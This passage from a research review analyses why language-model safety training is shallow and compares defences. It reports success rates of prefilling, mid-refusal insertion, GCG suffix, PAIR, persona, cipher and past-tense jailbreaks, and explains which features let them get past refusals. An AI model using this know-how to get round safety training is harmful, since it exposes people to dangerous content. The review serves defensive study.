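The sum is zero when the two models agree. If the trained model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.01, that word adds about 4 to the sum. The researchers fed both models the same harmful requests followed by the same harmful answers, and computed the divergence at every position. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8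 at the start and about 0.5 later.

The KL curve is suggestive, but factors other than safety also affect it. Once an answer is under way, its next word is easier to predict, so any two competent models will tend to agree more. Bach and colleagues also found that the tokens the base model still preferred were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so part of the divergence comes from style.

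Prefilling is a more direct test because it measures what the model does. Llama 2 7B Chat gave almost no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40. The base model, which had no safety training, answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, so little of the safety training's effect seems to remain after 40 tokens.

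In one test, models that did not refuse at once almost never refused later, which also fits this account. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 800 harmful queries under six kinds of attack. The model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70B version, the counts were 441 and two.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most at the first tokens. The researchers then added a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later ones much less. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This difference is hard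 to explain unless the model's safety depended mostly on those first few tokens.

### What newer models do

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) repeated the prefilling test on models newer than Llama 2 (2023) and the Gemma model (early 2024), using harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token opening reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in most models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

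These figures probably make the newer models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, so a model that changes the subject or turns the answer into a warning would count as a failure. But the fall is so large that the counting method is unlikely to explain most of it.

Some evidence suggests that later models do not simply continue whatever words appear in their own turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier replies and then asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts in which an assistant misbehaved. In a test with harmless content, the researchers inserted reasoning in favour of an option that the model normally rejects, and the model returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time. Neither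 test used jailbreak requests, and Opus 4.5 is about a year old. It is fairly safe to say that open models up to 2025 had shallow alignment, but it is less clear how much of it remains in the best models of late 2026.

### Why the opening learns most

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallow effect to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it wrote itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to learn from. Neither process therefore trains the model to stop and refuse after it has begun a harmful answer.

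Bach and colleagues look for the cause in the training signal. The loss for an answer is a sum with one term per token. Early tokens are part of the context for every later term, so the weights that produce them receive a signal from many terms. The last tokens contribute only to their own terms, and their signal has to pass through a longer context. This may well contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same argument applies to everything a language model learns, and models do learn to write long programs whose last lines are correct.

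Their experiment is more informative than their argument. They ran the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B side by side, and at each step lowered the score of every token that the base model scored higher than the trained model did, in proportion to the difference. This amplified whatever safety training had changed. Attacks that prefilled four tokens then succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 47.5%, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. So the training had made refusal more likely even after the first few tokens, but by too little to affect the answer without amplification.

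Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical account based on the tendency of language models to continue as they began, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its strict form, however small ε is, the base model gives every token of a training answer after some position a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

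The rest follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, a small increase in its score raises the logarithm of p at a rate of 1 − p. That rate is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1, and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Training therefore strongly affects the uncertain first words of a refusal and has almost no effect on the predictable words that follow. Lyu and colleagues prove that, as a result, both supervised refusal training and DPO leave the late predictions close to the base model's. In DPO this also applies to the rejected answer, because once a harmful answer is well under way, its next words are nearly certain and training barely suppresses them.

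Two of the theorem's assumptions limit what it shows. First, it assumes that the model is nearly certain of the next token after the first few positions. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token did rise sharply after those positions, but only to about 0.5, not 0.99. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a soft version of their assumption. At a probability of 0.5, the response rate is still 0.5, which would slow learning without stopping it. Second, the theorem requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of training steps grows. This caps how far the weights can move in total, so the theorem describes light training better than heavy training.

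If models follow whatever course they are on, as the theory holds, a harmful passage should be able to redirect them in the middle of a refusal as well as at the start. Qi's account does not predict this. Lyu and colleagues tested it by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on both Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. A model can therefore refuse for many tokens and still go on to produce harmful text, so a longer refusal is not necessarily more robust.

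### A worked example with DPO

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two logarithms, one for each answer in a training pair. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the loss is the same whichever tokens produce the difference. Training on pairs therefore doesn't force a model to learn what is wrong with the whole harmful answer.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training makes the refusal's opening 148 times more likely, which adds 5 to the gap. Suppose it also makes each of the first five tokens of the harmful answer about 1,100 times less likely, which adds 7 per token, or 35 in all. The gap is now 40, even if the probabilities of later tokens have not changed.

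| | Start of training | After the openings have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | 0 | 40 |
| Loss, −log σ(0.1 × gap) | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| Gradient weight, σ(−0.1 × gap) | 0.5 | 0.018 |

The gradient weight multiplies the update from the whole pair, so the fiftieth token of the harmful answer now receives about one twenty-eighth of the update it would have had at the start. Training changes that token's probability little from then on. The pair looks almost perfectly learned, although the model may still complete the harmful answer if someone supplies the opening.

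Zhao, Cai and colleagues derived the same saturation in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) and found signs of it in practice. In their models, DPO changed the predictions mainly at the first few tokens. After a harmful opening, the DPO model was less likely than the original model to produce the words of a safe reply. DPO lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to that of the refusal, and the probability it frees can go to responses that are neither.

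Saturation slows learning but doesn't set a fixed limit on how far into the output training reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Standard DPO averaged 3.3 across three models, while a version with a staged curriculum averaged 9.0 and resisted prefilling better. The same kind of loss can therefore affect later tokens much more when developers organise the training differently.

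### Pairs that begin with the same words

A partial fix is to pair safe and harmful responses that share an opening. If both start with the same 20 tokens, those tokens change both logarithms equally and cancel out of the gap, so the model has to tell the responses apart by what follows. However, the first few tokens after the responses diverge can then open the gap, just as the first words of the answer did before. To cover the whole answer, the pairs would have to diverge at many different points.

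Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tried something related. They noticed that about half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same five words, whereas the most common opening among answers to harmless requests accounted for about 1%. They suspected that models learn such a formula much as they would learn any fixed string. On one batch of four harmful requests, they measured how strongly different target answers would push on the model's output layer:

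| Target answer | Loss | Gradient size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
| Safe answer written for the request | 1.23 | 7.34 |

The fixed refusal behaved much like the unrelated sentence. The researchers then sampled 50 of the model's own responses to each request and built DPO pairs in which the preferred response was both safe and helpful. Such a response may start the same way as a harmful one, which would weaken the shortcut.

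The gains were modest. For Vicuna 7B, harmful answers to AdvBench requests fell from 7.56% with standard pairs to 3.53%. After further training on harmless data, these rates rose to 48.53% and 45.83%, so most of the protection disappeared in both cases. The study measured how well safety survives later training, not resistance to jailbreaks, and it did not match its pairs by opening. The idea that shared openings produce deeper refusals therefore still rests more on algebra than on evidence.

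### Training refusals that start mid-answer

The remedy with the most evidence behind it supplies the examples that normal data lack. Qi and colleagues took a harmful request, added the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and trained the model to refuse from there. Half of the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat only 256 such examples, along with harmless instructions to preserve its other abilities:

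| Attack | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The prefilling results are close to an in-distribution test, since the training examples also had harmful openings. The suffix and sampling results are better evidence for the theory, because the training contained neither attack and both work by getting the model past its opening refusal. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

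Lyu and colleagues then showed that this protection closely follows the training. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat in three ways and tested each version with harmful passages of different lengths. The third version learned to recover from harmful passages inserted into its refusals, at whichever of 32 random positions was most likely to make the model stop refusing.

| Training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens |
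| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after an inserted passage | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on harmful openings helped against insertions, but less than it helped against openings. Both special versions had trained on 50-token passages and did much worse against 100-token prefilled openings. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that protection weakened as openings got longer. Gemma 2 9B with mid-answer refusal training refused only 58.1% of AdvBench requests after a 500-token opening.

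Yuan, Jiao and colleagues went further with a method called DeRTa. It also places a random stretch of a harmful answer before the refusal, but adds a second loss that trains the model to say "sorry" at every single position in the harmful answer. One harmful answer of 300 tokens thus gives 300 lessons in stopping. The loss leaves out the harmful words themselves, so the model does not learn to write them. On Llama 3 70B, the average success rate over six attacks fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. The researchers also trained DPO on the same safety data, and tested the first part of their method by itself:

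| Attack | Ordinary refusals | DPO | Random harmful opening only | Full DeRTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a text | 95.0% | 85.0% | 25.0% | 4.0% |
| Completing code | 86.0% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR rewording | 76.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 24.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts from the web | 41.0% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 1.5% |
| Cipher with harmful examples | 51.5% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% |

DPO did poorly even though it was trained on the same harmful answers. It clearly helped only against the cipher attack, which puts examples of harmful responses in the prompt. Most of the improvement came from the loss that teaches the model to stop at every position. This loss was especially important for code, where the harm becomes visible only as the model fills in the program.

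DeRTa also made the model refuse 64.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 18.8%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered this to 18.0%, while average attack success rose to 13.2%. The test used the remaining XSTest prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues' method, DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), combines mid-answer refusals with NPO, which lowers the probability of harmful answers. Each goal has its own term in the loss, so training towards refusal doesn't weaken when harmful answers become unlikely. A weighted version emphasises words such as "cannot" that turn a harmful answer into a refusal. On Llama 3 8B, prefilling attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time against the original model, 21.0% after DPO, 5.5% after DOOR and 3.4% after weighted DOOR. Supervised training on mid-answer refusals without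 NPO reduced the rate to 7.1%, so most of the improvement came from those examples.

Training on mid-answer refusals can also make a model less safe. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues added them when training base models from scratch, and Llama 3 8B then gave harmful answers to 77.37% of plain AdvBench requests, compared with 41.86% after training on fixed refusals alone. In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 23.87% to 15.73%. The researchers warn that putting unsafe text before the refusal can lead a model to produce such text. Qi and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused reliably, which may be safer.

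### Checking again, or deciding before answering

Chat software places a few special tokens before each of the assistant's turns, and safety training has taught models to refuse or comply at that point. Any-Depth Alignment, a defence by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, inserts the same tokens again partway through an answer, without changing the model's weights. In one version, the model then generates up to 20 tokens separately from the answer, and the software stops the answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, a simple classifier uses the model's internal representation at the inserted tokens.

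After a 500-token harmful opening, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests on its own. The branching version raised this to 90.8%, and the classifier raised it to 100%. With the classifier, refusal rates stayed close to 100% across the open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma, the classifier also cut the average success rate of GCG and three rewording attacks from more than 50% to 2%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the branching version restored the refusal rate to over 95%. Each classifier check took about 25 milliseconds.

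Deep into a harmful answer, the model's internal state still shows that the text is harmful, even though the model keeps writing it. The classifier worked nearly as well on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused when given a second chance, so the signal probably doesn't depend on strong refusal training. These results support the premise of circuit breakers, that harmful answers look different inside the model. "Shallow" should therefore mean that ordinary safety training fails to connect that difference to the output after the first few tokens.

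The defence may let a few harmful tokens reach the user before a check, and anyone running an open model can turn the checks off. An attacker who knows about the classifier could also look for harmful text that it misses.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that early tokens steer the rest of the output, so they have the model use those tokens to make a better decision. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a label (comply or refuse), and then the reply. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the label in a conversation's last turn is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers built each training conversation from a harmful or a harmless request, so they know the correct label and don't need a judge. A second version also lets the model redirect the user safely, and uses a judge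 to score the reply.

Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies an average of 59.9% of the time without a defence, 69.4% with DPO on the same data and 90.4% with the label-based reward. Instructing the untrained model to assess and decide raised its average to 66.3%. The defended model did worst on attacks written by people, giving safe replies 58.5% of the time, up from 38.0%. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

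Removing the label reduced safety on every set of attacks, and on the human-written ones it left the model less safe than the undefended model, even though the assessment was still there. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less, but the model refused more harmless requests. The KL divergence between the model before and after training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the label and then fades. The effect of training is still concentrated near the start, but the model now assesses the situation before committing to a response.

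ShallowDefend does not remove the weakness that prefilling exploits. Ma and colleagues found that overwriting the label can make the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who can write the model's output could supply the wrong label. The design suits services where users control only their own messages. The tests also used attacks scripted in advance, and the researchers leave adaptive attackers as an open problem.

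### Attacks that never meet a refusal

For a harmful answer to appear, the model has to start complying and then carry on:

P(harmful answer) = P(starts to comply) × P(carries on, once started)

Shallow alignment is a claim about the second factor. It explains prefilling very well, because the attacker sets the first factor to 1 and nothing later stops the response. It explains adversarial suffixes almost as well, because the standard search looks for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. Both attacks get the model past a refusal it would otherwise have given.

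In role-play and translation jailbreaks, the model starts to comply without anyone supplying the first words of its response. Shallow alignment explains why it doesn't stop later, but not why it failed to refuse at the start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that the idea does not explain every vulnerability.

A defence could still stop such attacks by making the model less likely to continue once it starts complying. Suppose a persona gets a model to start complying 60% of the time, and the model then continues 95% of the time, so the attack succeeds 57% of the time. Cutting the continuation rate to 10% would reduce overall success to 6%, even if the model started complying just as often. DeRTa's results fit this pattern. Attack success fell from 41.0% to 1.5% for jailbreak prompts from the web, which often rely on personas, and from 76.0%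 to 24.0% for PAIR.

Other attempts did not carry over in this way. Gemma 2 9B with mid-answer refusal training gave way to AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt in readable language, 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original model. The tests by Zhao and colleagues on Llama 3 8B show the limit most clearly:

| Defence | Prefilling | GCG suffix | Multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
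| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| Supervised mid-answer refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% |

Zhao and colleagues regard resistance to prefilling as a reliable sign of general robustness. Among the methods they trained themselves, the ranking against prefilling roughly matches the ranking against multi-turn attacks. But DOOR cut prefilling success by about nine tenths and multi-turn success by only 3 percentage points. Circuit breakers did far better than DOOR in multi-turn conversations, even though prefilling succeeded against them far more often in these tests than the 3.3% that Zou and colleagues reported. That comparison is loose, because a different team trained the circuit-breaker model on different data. Still, if multi-turn attacks worked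 mainly because safety training is shallow, the defences that fixed this should have stopped more of them.

The most likely explanation is that stopping midway also requires the model to recognise the harm, and it learned to recognise harm from blunt harmful answers to blunt requests. A chapter of a thriller or the sixth message of a friendly conversation may not resemble those examples closely enough to trigger the refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their models did poorly because the refusal training included no long conversations.

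The evidence on translation is thinner. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues trained DeRTa only on English safety data, then tested it with 200 crime-related requests in each of English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese. Attack success was between 1.0% and 3.0% in all five. Rare languages are a harder test, because these five are major languages with plenty of pretraining text, and a model that can follow a request in French can probably also tell what the request is for.

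## The case that refusals hold only near the training examples

Role-play and translation attacks work because the model never starts to refuse. A third group of researchers thinks this happens because refusal training teaches a model the surface features of the harmful requests in its training examples, such as their wording and format. In their view, the more a request differs from those examples, the less likely the model is to refuse it. If so, training a model to refuse even after it has begun answering doesn't address the main weakness, and contrastive training helps only with requests similar to its examples.

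### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, the two explanations that researchers still use to sort attacks. Shallow alignment is mostly a theory about competing objectives, where a model's training to refuse conflicts with its other training.

The third view is based on mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand and act on a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered. Attacks that exploited one or both weaknesses worked on nearly all the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models of early 2023.

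They argue that larger models will not fix either problem. The objectives conflict because of what developers train for. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, so the mismatch can grow unless safety training expands to cover them. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Mismatched generalisation is easy to blame after an attack has worked. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a given form of request was missing from it. Experiments in which the researchers chose the training data are better evidence.

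### What the model trained on suffixes learned

The Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, called R2D2, is the clearest early example. Its weakness against PAIR is well known, but the fuller results from Zou and colleagues show a more interesting pattern:

| Attack | What happens to the harmful request | Refusal-trained Mistral | R2D2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | Stays the same, with a suffix added | 88.7% | 7.8% |
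| Hand-written jailbreaks | Stays the same, inside other text | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| AutoDAN | Stays the same, inside other text | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| Translation | Changes language | 34.1% | 4.7% |
| PAIR | Changes wording | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP, a relative of PAIR | Changes wording | 85.8% | 68.7% |

R2D2 resisted hand-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN fairly well, although their readable prose looks nothing like a GCG suffix. Like GCG, these attacks leave the request unchanged, so R2D2 may have learned to refuse whenever a blunt harmful request appears in the prompt, whatever surrounds it. It also complied with fewer plain harmful requests, down from 57.8% to 16.5%. Translation changes every word but leaves the request blunt, whereas PAIR and TAP tend to soften it, so the bluntness may matter more than the exact words.

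This failure is less extreme than memorising suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues also compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a closer match because it shares R2D2's base model and much of its training. R2D2 did better against every attack, but the gains were uneven, so they concluded that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks.

### Harmless requests that resemble the training data

A model that has learned the wording of harmful requests should also refuse harmless ones with the same wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this on an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. They had GPT-4o take the harmful requests from a refusal-training set and remove only the harmful part. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about getting documents out of it legally. They then produced three more versions,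 each less similar to the original. After fine-tuning, the model refused these harmless requests at the following rates:

| Harmless version | Before fine-tuning | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful part removed | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Lightly paraphrased | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| Some details dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
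| Only the gist kept | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The refusal-only results prove little, because a model trained only on refusals will refuse almost anything. The last column is better evidence, and there the model refused less as the requests moved away from the training data. It still refused 45% of the requests that kept only the gist, so it must have learned broader cues than exact wording.

The ordinary instructions in that experiment had little in common with the harmful requests, so the model could tell the two sets apart by topic or style. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 such instructions in their main comparison, the model refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. When they replaced those instructions with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones, the refusal rate fell to 0.99%. Compliance with three sets of mostly undisguised harmful requests rose from 0–1.4%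 to 2.1–8.0%, compared with 80% or more before safety training.

This is a good argument for pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones in training. If the two share most of their words, the model has to use something other than those words to tell them apart. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learns to recognize the harm itself, since it could instead learn a short list of harmful words.

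Classifiers learn similar shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined guard models, which label other models' responses as harmful or harmless. In one widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". A guard can learn from this that refusal wording means a response is safe, and the guard trained on that set was the most sensitive to such wording.

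### Whether the model already knows better

A model might rely on surface cues because it lacks better knowledge, or it might have that knowledge and fail to use it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (which appeared at ICML as *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*). They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, plus 30,000 helpful examples. They then tested it on plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack absent from the training data.

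For each attack, they first took the model's single most likely answer. They then sampled many answers and kept the best, so the attack failed if the model gave at least one safe answer. This is a test of what the model can do, not a defence, since a deployed system would need a reliable judge to choose the safe answer. The same table shows their own method, which trains the model to reason before it answers:

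| Attack | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning, one answer | Reasoning, best of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts from the web | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Cipher role-play | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions about the past | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 4.0% |

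The best-of-64 results are too weak to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal-trained model has enough safety knowledge and that refusal training fails to bring it out. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one safe answer in 64 is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, so a model that complies 98% of the time would usually pass. The results do show that the model can still refuse, but a model can also produce an occasional refusal by luck, without having understood the request. Running the same test on a model without refusal training would help to separate luck from knowledge.

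The effect of more data is stronger evidence for the third view. The larger dataset cut the model's compliance with plain requests by about half, from 7.5% with only 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful examples. But the success rate of web jailbreaks rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, the cipher attack from 50% to 58%, and persuasion from 84% to 92%. Only questions about the past became less effective, falling from 66% to 50%. More examples of plain requests mainly taught the model to refuse plain requests. But the larger dataset also had twelve times as many helpful examples, which may have made the model more willing to comply in general.

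To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues borrow a bound from research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and tested on another:

test error ≤ training error + d(training data, test data) + λ

The term d measures how far apart the two kinds of data are in the model's internal representations, and λ is an error that training this model cannot remove. More examples of plain requests reduce the training error but may not reduce d. When Wang and colleagues plotted the representations at layer 22, the refusal-trained model had separated plain harmful requests from helpful ones, but the unseen attacks were mixed in with the helpful requests. In models with circuit breakers, the attacks lay closer to the plain harmful requests and apart from the helpful ones.

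The plots fit the explanation, but the bound is only an upper limit, so the model may not fail even when the distance is large. A two-dimensional plot also discards most of the information in a representation.

### Training on guided reasoning

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* trains a model on worked reasoning instead of short refusals. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines instructing it to reason in several steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and then write an answer that followed from the score. A second model discarded reasoning that ignored the guidelines, and a third discarded answers that did not refuse. The researchers then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained Llama on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to reason this way without the guidelines. Users see only the final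 answer.

The average success rate over the four unseen attacks fell from 61.4% with ordinary refusals to 16.3% with reasoning. For the 70B version of Llama, it fell from 69.1% to 15.3%. A single answer from the 8B model was about as safe on average as the best of 64 answers from the refusal-trained model, though less safe against persuasion.

A smaller experiment on Llama 3 8B tested which guidelines mattered. It used the smaller dataset:

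| Training | Web jailbreaks | Cipher role-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning steps only | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| With reflection and a safety score | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| With an answer tied to the score | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning alone solved the cipher attack but barely helped against web jailbreaks. In one example, the model described the persona's reply as extremely harmful, scored it 0.0 for safety, and then gave it anyway. This failure to act on a harm it had identified is much better evidence of unused knowledge than the best-of-64 test. Ma and colleagues found something similar with ShallowDefend, where removing the explicit decision to comply or refuse did more damage than removing the assessment before it.

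Another possible explanation for the gains is that Llama learned some of its safety knowledge from GPT-4o instead of drawing on its own. GPT-4o wrote both the refusals and the reasoning, but several paragraphs of reasoning contain much more information about why a request is harmful than a short refusal, which contains almost none. The researchers also checked whether the training made the model less useful. On coding, mathematics and tool-use tests, it did slightly better on average than the refusal-trained model, but these tests don't measure whether it refuses more harmless requests that look harmful.

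PAIR still succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B reasoning model, compared with 96% after ordinary refusal training. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attempts used invented roles or scenarios, so they added a guideline about roles to the prompt. PAIR's success rate then fell to 14%, and to 4% for the 70B model. The same guideline did not help the refusal-trained 8B model, so the reasoning training had made the model better at using new guidelines. But the researchers wrote the guideline after studying PAIR's successes, so PAIR was no longer an unseen attack.

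They also applied their method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, and compared the method with existing defences. One was latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to stay safe while an adversary alters its internal activations.

| Defence | Questions about the past | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's safety training only | 21.0% | 32.0% |
| With guided reasoning | 6.0% | 26.0% |
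| With circuit breakers | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| With LAT | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Circuit breakers and LAT both beat guided reasoning on these two attacks without training on any examples of reasoning, which counts against the idea that refusals need explicit reasoning to generalise. Meta's own training had also reduced web jailbreaks to 2% and the cipher attack to zero, so not all refusal training generalises as badly as training on 5,000 plain examples did. Meta may have trained on similar attacks, or its model may have learned a more general rule from larger and more varied data.

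### What a repair by data shows

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past often got it past the refusal training of leading models. They then tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 rephrased requests, covering 50 harmful behaviours, with a refusal for each, and tested it on 50 other behaviours. The number of refusals stayed the same while the number of ordinary conversations in the training mix varied:

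| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Attack success within 20 attempts | Harmless borderline requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred fine-tuning examples were enough, and the protection carried over to harmful behaviours absent from those examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore already recognise these behaviours in past-tense requests, but had not learned that the rule against helping applied there too. This fits the third view and suggests that developers can fix such gaps with few examples once they know about them.

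The test used the same disguise as the training, so the repair does not show that the model learned a general rule about disguised requests. The increase in refusals of harmless requests also suggests that part of the improvement came from general caution. The 2% mix is the most convincing result because attack success fell by 50 percentage points while refusals of borderline requests rose by only 3.

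The gap lasted for at least a year in deployed models. OpenAI (2025) tested its own and Anthropic's models on about 20 kinds of jailbreak and found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were generally robust but most vulnerable to questions about the past. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more consistently vulnerable to these questions, while o3, a reasoning model, resisted them better. Older, better-known persona attacks had largely stopped working on the Claude models, as expected if refusals follow the training data. However, some questions about the past are ordinary history questions, and a model that describes how governments once spread racist propaganda has not necessarily failed. The gap therefore partly reflects the difficulty of deciding what to allow.

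*Rapid Response* (2024) offers some evidence that repairs can extend beyond the attacks they target. The study fine-tuned a guard model on a few observed jailbreaks and variations generated from them. The guard then also blocked more attacks of other kinds, with only a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. How far the protection extends depends on how similar the next attack is to those used in training.

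### Choosing examples that cover more ground

If refusals hold only near the training examples, developers can try to make those examples more representative of harmful requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training has two sources of error. It may miss the worst input close to a training prompt, or the prompts may not represent the variety of language people use. Hu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on the first and neglected the second.

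Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from harmful answers and uses a diffusion language model, a type that can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer, to generate varied prompts for each one. It then trains the target model to refuse those prompts while an adversary alters their input vectors. On Llama 3 8B, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random alterations | Generated prompts | At least one attack |
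| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Vector attacks on fixed prompts | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's overall improvement is large, but it comes almost entirely from generated prompts, the kind it trained on. DAT did no better than circuit breakers against GCG and about the same against PAIR. The other defences, which were trained without generated prompts, did badly against them but resisted PAIR's reworded requests fairly well. The table is therefore stronger evidence that refusals hold only near the training examples than that DAT fixes the problem.

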